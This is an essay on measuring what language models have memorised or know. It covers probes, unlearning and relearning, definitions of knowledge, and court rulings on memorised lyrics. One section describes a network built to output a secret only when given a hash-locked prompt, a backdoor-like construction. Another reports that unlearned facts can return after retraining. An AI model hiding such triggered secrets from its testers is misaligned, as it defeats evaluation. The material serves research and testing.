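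A prompt that gets a model to reject nonsense can also lead it to reject sensible questions. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a similar prompt with his own questions. GPT-3 dismissed some meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. A test therefore needs sensible questions as much as absurd ones, because a model that rejected every question would catch all the nonsense without understanding any of it.

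### When does failure count as evidence?

An untried prompt may always work better, so testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. Failure can still be evidence of absence if the prompt usually works on strings the model has memorised. Suppose a prompt recovers 90 of 100 digests that a model is known to have memorised, then fails on a new one. A tester who had thought it 50% likely that the model had memorised the new digest should now think it about 9% likely. If the prompt had recovered only one of the 100, the failure would lower the probability only to 49.7%.

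The 100 digests have to be similar to the new one, which is hard to arrange. A tester can tell that a model has memorised a digest only if some prompt has already recovered it, so the sample will contain too many digests that are easy to recover. Trying ten similar prompts also adds less evidence than it seems to, because whatever made the first one fail will probably make the others fail too.

Taking more samples from one prompt lets us estimate more precisely how probable the correct answer is after that prompt. If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, we can be 95% confident that this probability is below 0.3%. The answer could still be much more probable after a different prompt.

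### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models store facts that their outputs do not reveal. They collected correct and incorrect answers to each question, scored every answer, and calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The researchers call this perfect knowledge.

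K depends on where the scores come from. The researchers used three external scores, based only on the probabilities that a model outputs. The first was the probability of the answer given the question, the second was that probability adjusted for length, and the third was P(True), the probability that the model would call the answer correct when shown it. The internal score came from a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

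The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question, then added the correct answer by hand if it was missing.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
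|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in Gemma's 1,000 samples. "Perfect knowledge" overstates this result, since the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct and scored "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

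The probe gave the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Choosing the sample the probe ranked highest gave an accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

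In Sok and colleagues' first-token experiments, which did not need a probe, models were also better at recognising a correct start than at finding one. Searching over possible first characters helped little, because the models ranked their own wrong start higher.

### What else could the probe be reading?

A probe learns from examples of correct answers, so it might learn the facts itself instead of finding them in the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions from those in the test. For questions about marriages, they also ensured that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe is a simple classifier, and it could not have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from 2,000 other facts.

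It is harder to rule out that the probe recognises plausible answers rather than correct ones. The researchers used the model's own samples as the incorrect answers, so most were plausible. They also trained the probe on one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, using only questions the model could answer. The probe therefore had to distinguish between answers, not just detect whether the model knew the subject.

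The probe may still have gained an advantage simply by favouring tidy names. The correct answers in the training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the correct answers that the researchers added by hand also used that wording. The incorrect answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) demonstrate this kind of problem in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* When models wrote their own answers, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes a possible control, which is to add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to detect whether that word is right. Correct and incorrect answers each appear with both words, so an answer's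 length or style alone doesn't reveal whether the word is right.

Villuri and colleagues also argue that much supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. "Yes" was always the more probable answer, but usually by a smaller margin for invalid conclusions. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

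K depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*. But those results may not apply to every kind of fact. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a smaller gap between probes and answers on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning and bias.

A probe may also detect that a model is recalling something, regardless of whether the memory is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that wrong answers based on strong associations go through nearly the same internal steps as correct ones. But Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that a model's activations contain some information about its own memory. They trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read another model's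 activations did about as well as those that read the model's own, largely because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where the models differed, probes that read the model's own activations did modestly better, except in mathematics, where they had no advantage.

A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Villuri and colleagues tested the same small model on grid paths too long for it to follow, and neither the probe nor the output probabilities did much better than chance. They reasonably concluded that the model had not worked out the answer. But a probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces, and a fact can be in the weights without affecting those activations. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) mentions models in which probes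 found little, although the right prompts could still extract the information.

### Facts that return after retraining

Researchers can also look for facts in a model's weights by changing the weights. Deeb and Roger used this approach on unlearning, which is further training to make a model lose particular facts. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Then they retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157.

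On facts from the original training data, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested. One raised the model's loss on the facts, another scrambled its activations, and the third trained it on wrong answers. If unlearning had erased the facts, learning when one event happened would not have helped the model with the date of another.

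Retraining cannot reveal everything a model knows, and Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network. They taught the model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. With two of the unlearning methods, the model had less than 35% of its original accuracy after retraining. The unlearning may have removed those facts, or retraining may have failed to recover them.

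Hash pairs would suit this test well because knowing one password's digest does not help a model predict another's. A tester could train a chat model to answer questions about the digests of a few hundred passwords, then ask it for the digests of other passwords without letting it calculate them. Any correct answer would have to come from earlier training.

Other ways of bringing back unlearned facts are less informative. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising keywords in the prompt can revive supposedly forgotten knowledge, and that methods strong enough to prevent this also badly damage the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes current unlearning methods as fragile. But *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often work out a lost fact from related facts it still has, so a correct answer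 may not come from a surviving memory.

### Recovery or new learning?

A model that states a fact after being retrained on it may have learned it again. One way to check is to compare how fast it learns the fact with how fast a model never trained on that fact does. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on facts they had unlearned and compared them with a model trained without those facts. Most of the unlearned models quickly regained the facts. The study's own method slowed this down, but not as much as leaving the facts out of training.

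A better test uses retraining data that contains no information about the target. Deeb and Roger checked that their invented birthdays met this condition by retraining a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When they hid the birthdays inside another model, retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest from 35% to 83%, far more than new learning could explain.

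Facts can even return without any special effort to recover them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, whose answers came from different ranges. They then trained it only on new people with answers from B's range. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the A facts again, so the recovery must have come from information it had retained.

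The new facts had shifted the model's internal states for all the A facts in the same direction, towards B's answers. The differences between those states survived, but the model could no longer turn them into correct answers. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They saw a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model that had learned its facts from ordinary text. Its recall of the old facts recovered when they trained it on arbitrary facts about invented people, but kept declining when they used real products and their manufacturers. Removing one direction from each change to the weights restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction did nothing. The edit contained no information about those facts, so this is strong evidence that the model had kept them.

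A falling score therefore does not show that a model has lost a memory. Wei and colleagues planted passages 256 times in training data and tracked how well models memorised them. Memorisation rose while the copies were appearing, peaked after the last one and then declined. The decline could mean that the models lost the text, lost access to it, or both.

### Looking for strings in the weights

An experiment with small networks suggests that reading out everything a network has memorised can be very hard, even with full access to its weights. Researchers trained each network to accept 16 secret binary strings and reject all others. They then tried to recover the secrets by starting from a random string and changing it bit by bit to raise the network's output, or by using the weights to suggest a starting string.

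The result depended on which wrong strings the network was trained on. When these were random, the best search method recovered an average of at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets for every type of network. When many were near misses, with a few bits of a secret flipped, the searches still worked on networks with one hidden layer. On networks with three hidden layers, the best method recovered an average of between 0.25 and 2 secrets, depending on the design. One of these results was barely better than random guessing with the same amount of computation.

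Although nobody had designed the networks to hide anything, training on near misses had led them to reject strings that were almost right. A search therefore no longer received any signal that it was getting closer, much as a combination lock gives no sign that all but one of the digits are correct.

The researchers also trained a transformer to read secrets from a network's weights, using thousands of networks whose secrets were known. On three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets, its 16 best guesses included 1.82 of the secrets on average, and its 1,024 best included 3.28. Searching from strings suggested by the first layer's weights recovered 1.68. Unlike a language model, these networks can only accept or reject strings, not write them out, but finding the prompt that makes a language model output a string is a similar search.

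### The limit set by cryptography

A network could also hide a fact so well that no feasible method would find it. Suppose somebody builds a network that calculates the hash H(x) of its prompt x and compares it with a stored digest y. The network then behaves as follows:

- if H(x) = y, it outputs a secret s
- otherwise, it gives an ordinary reply

A tester who finds a prompt that produces the secret s has found a preimage of y. A general method for finding such prompts could therefore invert the hash function, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Reading the weights would not reveal such a prompt, since they contain y but not x. The builder could also encrypt s with a key derived from x, so that the weights would not reveal s either.

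This protection depends on the prompt being hard to guess. If y is 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99, a tester can try "password". If the prompt is a random 128-bit string, no feasible amount of prompting will find it. Retraining the model on other facts would not help, because the obstacle is the missing prompt rather than a learned tendency to give the wrong answer.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a lock, and someone inspecting the network might notice that it calculates a hash. The argument rules out a test that works on every possible network, but a test could still work well on facts that a model learned from web pages.

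The same example shows a problem with a strict definition of absence. Deeb and Roger define a fact as removed when the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero, meaning that the weights would be no different, apart from chance, if the fact had been different. By this standard, a model that has memorised only the digest of a password still contains information about the password, because a different password would have left a different digest in the weights. But if the password is long and random, nobody could use that information to recover it.

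### What can support a claim of ignorance?

The best evidence that a model has not memorised a string comes from how the model was trained. If a tester hashes a new random string after training ends, the model cannot have memorised the digest. For older strings, someone has to search all the training data, including post-training data, for the string, partial copies of it, and versions with different capitalisation or encoding. Outsiders can do this only for models with public training data. The tester must also turn off web search.

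Even a perfect search rules out only memory, since the model might still calculate the digest or guess a common password.

Another approach compares models trained with and without the string. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes an established version of this, called counterfactual memorisation, which measures how much more likely a model is to produce a text if the text was in its training data. If both models are equally likely to produce it, including the text made no difference on that test, but both may still know it. For example, removing one tutorial that mentions the digest of "password" would change almost nothing, because thousands of other pages contain the digest. Training extra models is also expensive, so studies of this kind have been small.

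Capacity limits can show that a model has not memorised most of a long list, though not which entries are missing. A model with a billion parameters can hold about 28 million MD5 digests at the measured rate of 3.6 bits per parameter. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, it cannot hold more than 125 million even in principle. The model must therefore lack at least 87.5% of a list of a billion random digests, and probably lacks more than 97%.

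Differential privacy gives a guarantee for individual records. It is a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, usually by capping the record's influence on each update and adding random noise. For any possible outcome,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger protection. Suppose a random digest occurs in one record. An attacker with one guess would find the digest with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ if that record were left out of training, and with probability at most e^ε/2¹²⁸ + δ if it were included. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the first term is negligible and the limit is essentially δ. If δ is one in ten billion, the attacker's chance is at most about one in ten billion.

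This bound covers every prompt, probe and retraining method, including those not yet invented, as long as they bring in no outside information about the digest. Failed prompts cannot establish a limit this general, however many are tried. But the bound is useless for an easily guessed preimage. If an attacker without the record would guess "password" correctly one time in ten, multiplying by 3,000 gives a limit far above 100%.

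Repeated strings also weaken the guarantee. If a string occurs in n records, the bound uses nε instead of ε, and δ grows as well. With ε at 8, the limit for a 128-bit digest exceeds 100% once the digest occurs in twelve records. Differential privacy could therefore support a claim that a model has not memorised a digest that appears on a single page, but not a digest that appears on thousands.

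## What should count as knowing?

Two researchers can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about what it knows. Suppose a model has no tools and must answer immediately. Given `password:5f4dcc3b`, it continues with the correct 24 characters, which it must have memorised. But when asked which text has the MD5 digest 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99, it answers "letmein". The researchers could disagree about whether the model knows the preimage.

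### Five definitions and one model

Researchers have used at least five definitions of memorisation or knowledge. The table applies each to this model, first for the rest of the digest and then for the preimage.

| Definition | Has the model memorised the last 24 characters? | Does it know that "password" is the preimage? |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt produces the answer | Yes | Yes |
| The true prefix produces it | Yes | Unclear |
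| A prompt shorter than the answer produces it | Yes | No |
| Every fair question produces it | Does not apply | No |
| The model's internal states rank it first | Almost certainly | Unclear |

If any prompt will do, both answers are yes, but they mean nothing, because the prompt can contain the answer.

Prompting with the true prefix is a sensible test for the 24 characters, since the prompt copies the start of the training line. But "password" comes first in that line, so its true prefix is whatever came before, such as the line for "123456". A model could write "password" there because it has memorised the order of the list, without associating the word with its digest.

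If each token covers three characters, the last 24 characters take eight tokens and the prompt takes about five. The ratio of output to prompt is about 1.6, so the model has memorised those characters under the compression definition. The preimage, "password", is probably a single token. No prompt is shorter than one token, so the ratio can't exceed one and no model could count as having memorised the preimage under this definition.

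*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as known only if the model correctly answers every fair question about it, in both directions, so a model that fails the preimage question does not know the pair. The 24 characters alone are not a fact that anyone would ask about. The paper also has a weaker category, encoded facts, but it tests for these with completion prompts that stop just before the answer, which here would be at `password:`. Our prompt includes a quarter of the digest, so the completion does not show that the model has encoded the pair.

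To apply the last definition to the preimage, a tester would have to train a probe and see whether it ranks "password" above other words. The probe might do so even though the model answered "letmein". It might also rank "password" first for every digest, because "password" is such a common password. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that a different prompt may bring out knowledge that seems to exist only in a model's internal states.

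Dang and Mohaisen, who require several different prompts to work, give a reason to distrust the true prefix as a test of what a model knows. Carlini and colleagues had found that larger models complete more of their training text. But when Dang and Mohaisen tested Pythia models on famous quotations, the smallest (160 million parameters) completed 67% from their true prefixes, and the largest (12 billion) completed only 46%. The larger model is unlikely to have retained fewer quotations, so the true prefix may just be a worse cue for it.

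### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists studying human memory faced the same problem. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called information "available" if it is in a person's memory and "accessible" if the person can retrieve it under the test conditions.

In one experiment, 929 high-school students around Toronto listened to lists of words. Each category's name came before its words, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon". The students then wrote down all the words they remembered. Half of them had blank lines to fill in, and the other half had a sheet with the category names. The names helped most with a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students recalled about 35 words with them and about 16 without.

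Both groups had heard the words under the same conditions, so they must have had much the same information in memory when the test began. The students with blank lines had therefore stored many words that they could not retrieve.

Some of the extra words could have been guesses, since "bomb" is an easy guess for a weapon. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this using earlier data on the words people think of for each category. On one list of 24 words, where the category names helped relatively little, students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average. Guessing should have made about 0.16 of those words correct, but they gained 1.7 correct words.

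The same argument is stronger for language models, because a tester can give two prompts to exactly the same model, whereas people change when they take a test. When the students with blank lines got the category names for a second attempt, they remembered more words than before, but still fewer than the students who had the names from the start. People's recall also varies from one attempt to the next, as a model's does under sampling. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people took three recall tests in a row and produced only about half of the words on all three.

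In these terms, the last 24 characters of the digest are available to our model and accessible from at least one prompt. We don't know whether the connection between "password" and the digest is available, because we tried only one prompt for it and that prompt failed.

### Information for one question but not another

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use a puzzle to show that people can have information without being able to use it for every purpose. The puzzle is to find an English word that ends in "mt", and the answer is "dreamt". Most readers already knew the word and how to spell it, but could not recall it from its ending. Elga and Rayo think that solving the puzzle makes old information accessible for a new purpose.

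Another of their examples is very close to the hash case. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone mentions her name, he can say at once where she lives, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. It is unclear whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, because we would expect him to answer both questions if he did and neither if he didn't.

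Elga and Rayo therefore describe Jack with an access table, which lists the information he can use immediately in each kind of situation. Our model's table would list the hash's last 24 characters in the row for continuing `password:5f4dcc3b`, and nothing relevant in the row for the preimage question.

An access table is more informative than saying that a model partly knows a pair. Of two models that partly know a password and its digest, one might be able to give only the digest when prompted with the password, and the other only the password when prompted with the digest. Only the second would help somebody with a stolen digest.

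The access table leaves out how the model produces its answers. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only about fast delivery, not about whether the seller had the book in stock or printed it to order. Similarly, a model that could calculate MD5 instantly would have the same table as one that had memorised the digests. The table is therefore enough for a user, but not for someone who wants to find out what was in the training data.

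The rows can also be too narrow, since a table with a separate row for every prompt only lists outputs and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo look for a balance between this and rows so broad that the predictions are wrong. For the small models that Jang and colleagues trained, "asked for the capital" would be too broad a row, because one form of the request worked and another failed completely.

Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a person believes something if they can access it in at least one situation. This rule resembles the definition of knowing on which any successful prompt is enough, and the philosopher David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge. Elga and Rayo think the relationship between beliefs and access tables is too messy for any simple principle. As a rough guide, they use the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, on which believing something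 means being disposed to act and react as people expect of someone who believes it. They would say that a person has a belief if their access table predicts enough of that behaviour.

We would expect someone who knew the preimage to name it, to recognise it in a list and to reject a wrong one. Our model fails to name it. If it could still pick "password" out of a list of similar words when given the right digest, but not when given others, it would be a borderline case of knowing.

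### Definitions from epistemology

Philosophers usually think that knowing something takes more than answering correctly. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out how five philosophical definitions of knowledge might apply to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

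| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| True belief with a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that we cannot define in terms of belief | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that comes from aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

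Of the philosophers, 11% said that language models currently know things and 54% said they do not. Of the computer scientists, 34% said they do and 31% said they do not. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but that would not settle a disagreement about definitions.

In Fierro and colleagues' version of the true-belief standard, a model knows a fact only if it also believes everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama 3 8B, which answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this standard the model did not know that they are.

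Under two of the other definitions, the same model did know that platypuses are mammals. When asked to explain why step by step, it gave good reasons, which Fierro and colleagues accepted as a justification. It also passed the test based on predictions, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

Hash functions show how extreme the demand for consistency can be. The digest of every text follows logically from the definition of MD5, so anyone who knew the definition would have to know every digest. The definition of knowing based on predictions avoids this by including only relevant consequences, but someone still has to decide which ones are relevant, and that is much like deciding which questions are fair.

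The most popular definition requires a belief to come from aiming at the truth, which rules out lucky guesses. This is hard to define for a neural network, but Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for a difference between the internal processes of recall and guessing. With digests, a tester can check for luck more simply by asking the model about random ones.

Justification is harder to establish. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to training text that states the fact unambiguously. The line `password:5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99` might not qualify because it does not mention MD5.

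### One definition, or a class of prompts and a budget?

If we had to choose one definition, we would say that a model knows a fact when it correctly answers every fair question about it. When people say that a pharmacist knows the maximum dose of a drug, they expect the right answer however a customer words the question. The description is useful because it lets them predict the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. A model that gives the dose only after a sentence copied from a particular web page doesn't help a customer who has never seen the page. This definition also stops researchers from counting one success among thousands of prompts as knowledge.

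The alternative is that a model knows something only relative to a class of prompts and a budget of attempts and thinking. On this view, "fair" already refers to a class of prompts, and the result depends on how many of them the tester uses. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would usually pass all four that WikiProfile asks about a fact, but it would pass all of 20 such questions only 36% of the time. If the test instead requires only one success, adding prompts can only raise the score.

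How well a model recalls facts also depends on how much thinking it is allowed. GPT-5 scored much higher on WikiProfile with thinking than without, although its weights were the same, so it is hard to see why either score should count as the measure of what GPT-5 really knows.

A defender of the single definition could answer that a convention for choosing questions is enough. Examiners have to choose questions too, but we still say that a student knows French, not that she knows it relative to a particular exam. Testers could draw their questions from those that people actually ask, and require most answers to be right rather than all. The defender could also use Elga and Rayo's warning about narrow rows. If every prompt gets its own verdict, we are only recording the model's outputs, not explaining what it knows. And if all classes of prompts are equally good, any model that can copy text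 knows everything, relative to prompts that contain the answer.

But someone who holds the relative view need not treat all classes of prompts as equally good, because which class matters depends on the purpose. A company that sells a chatbot will care about ordinary questions. A person whose telephone number is in the training data will care about the prompts an attacker might try, since one that works exposes the number even if every ordinary question fails.

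The relative view seems right about disputed cases, and the single definition works well as shorthand for the rest. Nearly any reasonable set of questions will show that a large model knows the capital of France, so we can say so without qualification. Reasonable tests give conflicting results for our model and its digest, so it is clearer to say that the model can complete the digest after eight characters but did not name the preimage when asked.

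### Personal data and song lyrics

Regulators and courts have had to choose a definition, at least for their own purposes. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly, including by probabilistic methods, and that somebody could obtain such data from queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to decide case by case, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

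Whether a model passes this test depends on the class of prompts and the budget considered, though the opinion describes these in terms of likely means. A model could refuse every ordinary request for a telephone number and still fail if an attacker is likely to have the text that came before the number. It is also hard to show that a model passes by prompting alone, because failed prompts are weak evidence that the model lacks the information. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises organisations to set up a procedure for assessing both likelihoods and to document the results.

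In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I took a different approach to copyright in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. It answered without searching the web. Its answers contained mistakes, but the songs were clearly recognisable.

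OpenAI argued that the models contained no copy of the lyrics, because the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when a model processes a suitable prompt. It also argued that a user can provoke almost any output. As an example, it submitted a riddle with 13 questions, including what six times six is. Together, the one-word answers formed lines from two of the songs.

The court rejected both arguments. It treated the simple prompts as a way to prove that the models had memorised the lyrics, not as a condition for the lyrics being in the models. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex to have come out by chance, and that the riddle steered the model in a way that GEMA's questions did not. That distinction is sound, because the riddle gave a clue to every word, while GEMA's questions gave little more than the title.

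GEMA also did not have to find a separate record of each song in the weights. The court compared the models to MP3 files, which discard some of the sound, and to a kind of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture. It held that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of copying.

In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, LG München I decided that the lyrics were available in the models, and used their accessibility as evidence. Accessibility itself mattered when the court decided who was responsible for the chatbot's answers. It held OpenAI liable because the prompts were simple, but accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output. The judgment therefore needed different standards for the two questions.

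The court's method compares the output of simple prompts with known training data. It relies on the text being long enough to rule out chance, so it would not work for a preimage as short as "password".

The judgment is not final. MME (2026), a law firm's account, reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 and that the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges referred to a Hungarian case, then before the Court of Justice, that was expected to clarify some of the same questions.

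In July 2026, the Munich court ruled against another company, ordering Suno, which makes a music generator, to stop copying songs that GEMA represents (LG München I, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorisation in the model as copying, because the original can be extracted. It also points out that this contradicts a British ruling in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, which makes an image generator. In November 2025, the High Court in London decided that the generator's weights were not an infringing copy, since they did not store the pictures.

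### What to report

People who disagree about what "know" means can still use the same experiment if it is described fully. The following example uses invented results to show how a tester might report on our model with thinking and tools turned off.

| | Completing the digest | Naming the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt class | `password:` and the first eight characters | 20 wordings of the preimage question |
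| Attempts | One, with greedy decoding | 50 samples for each wording |
| Information supplied | 32 of the digest's 128 bits | The whole digest, but nothing else about the password |
| Controls | 1,000 digests of long random strings, each cut after eight characters | The same questions and number of samples, with random digests |
| Result | Correct, with no control completed | "password" in 4 of 1,000 answers, against 5 of 1,000 for random digests |

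The prompt class should include every kind of prompt the tester tried, not just those that worked. It should also include any instructions the model received beforehand. For some of their tests, GEMA's lawyers set up chatbots with instructions saying they were experts who knew all song lyrics. These instructions revealed no lyrics, but they may have made the models more willing to recite them.

The number of attempts matters because the four correct answers in the table would look like a success if the tester reported only those. They were probably guesses, since the model answered "password" about as often for the random digests used as controls.

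If the answer is a digest, testers can count how many bits of information the prompt supplies about it. For prose or lyrics, they can list the words that appear in both the prompt and the answer, and say whether the prompt makes any other words in the answer easier to guess.

When a model fails, the tester should report how often the same 20 wordings elicit preimages that the model is known to have memorised. If they never do, the wordings may have caused the failure.
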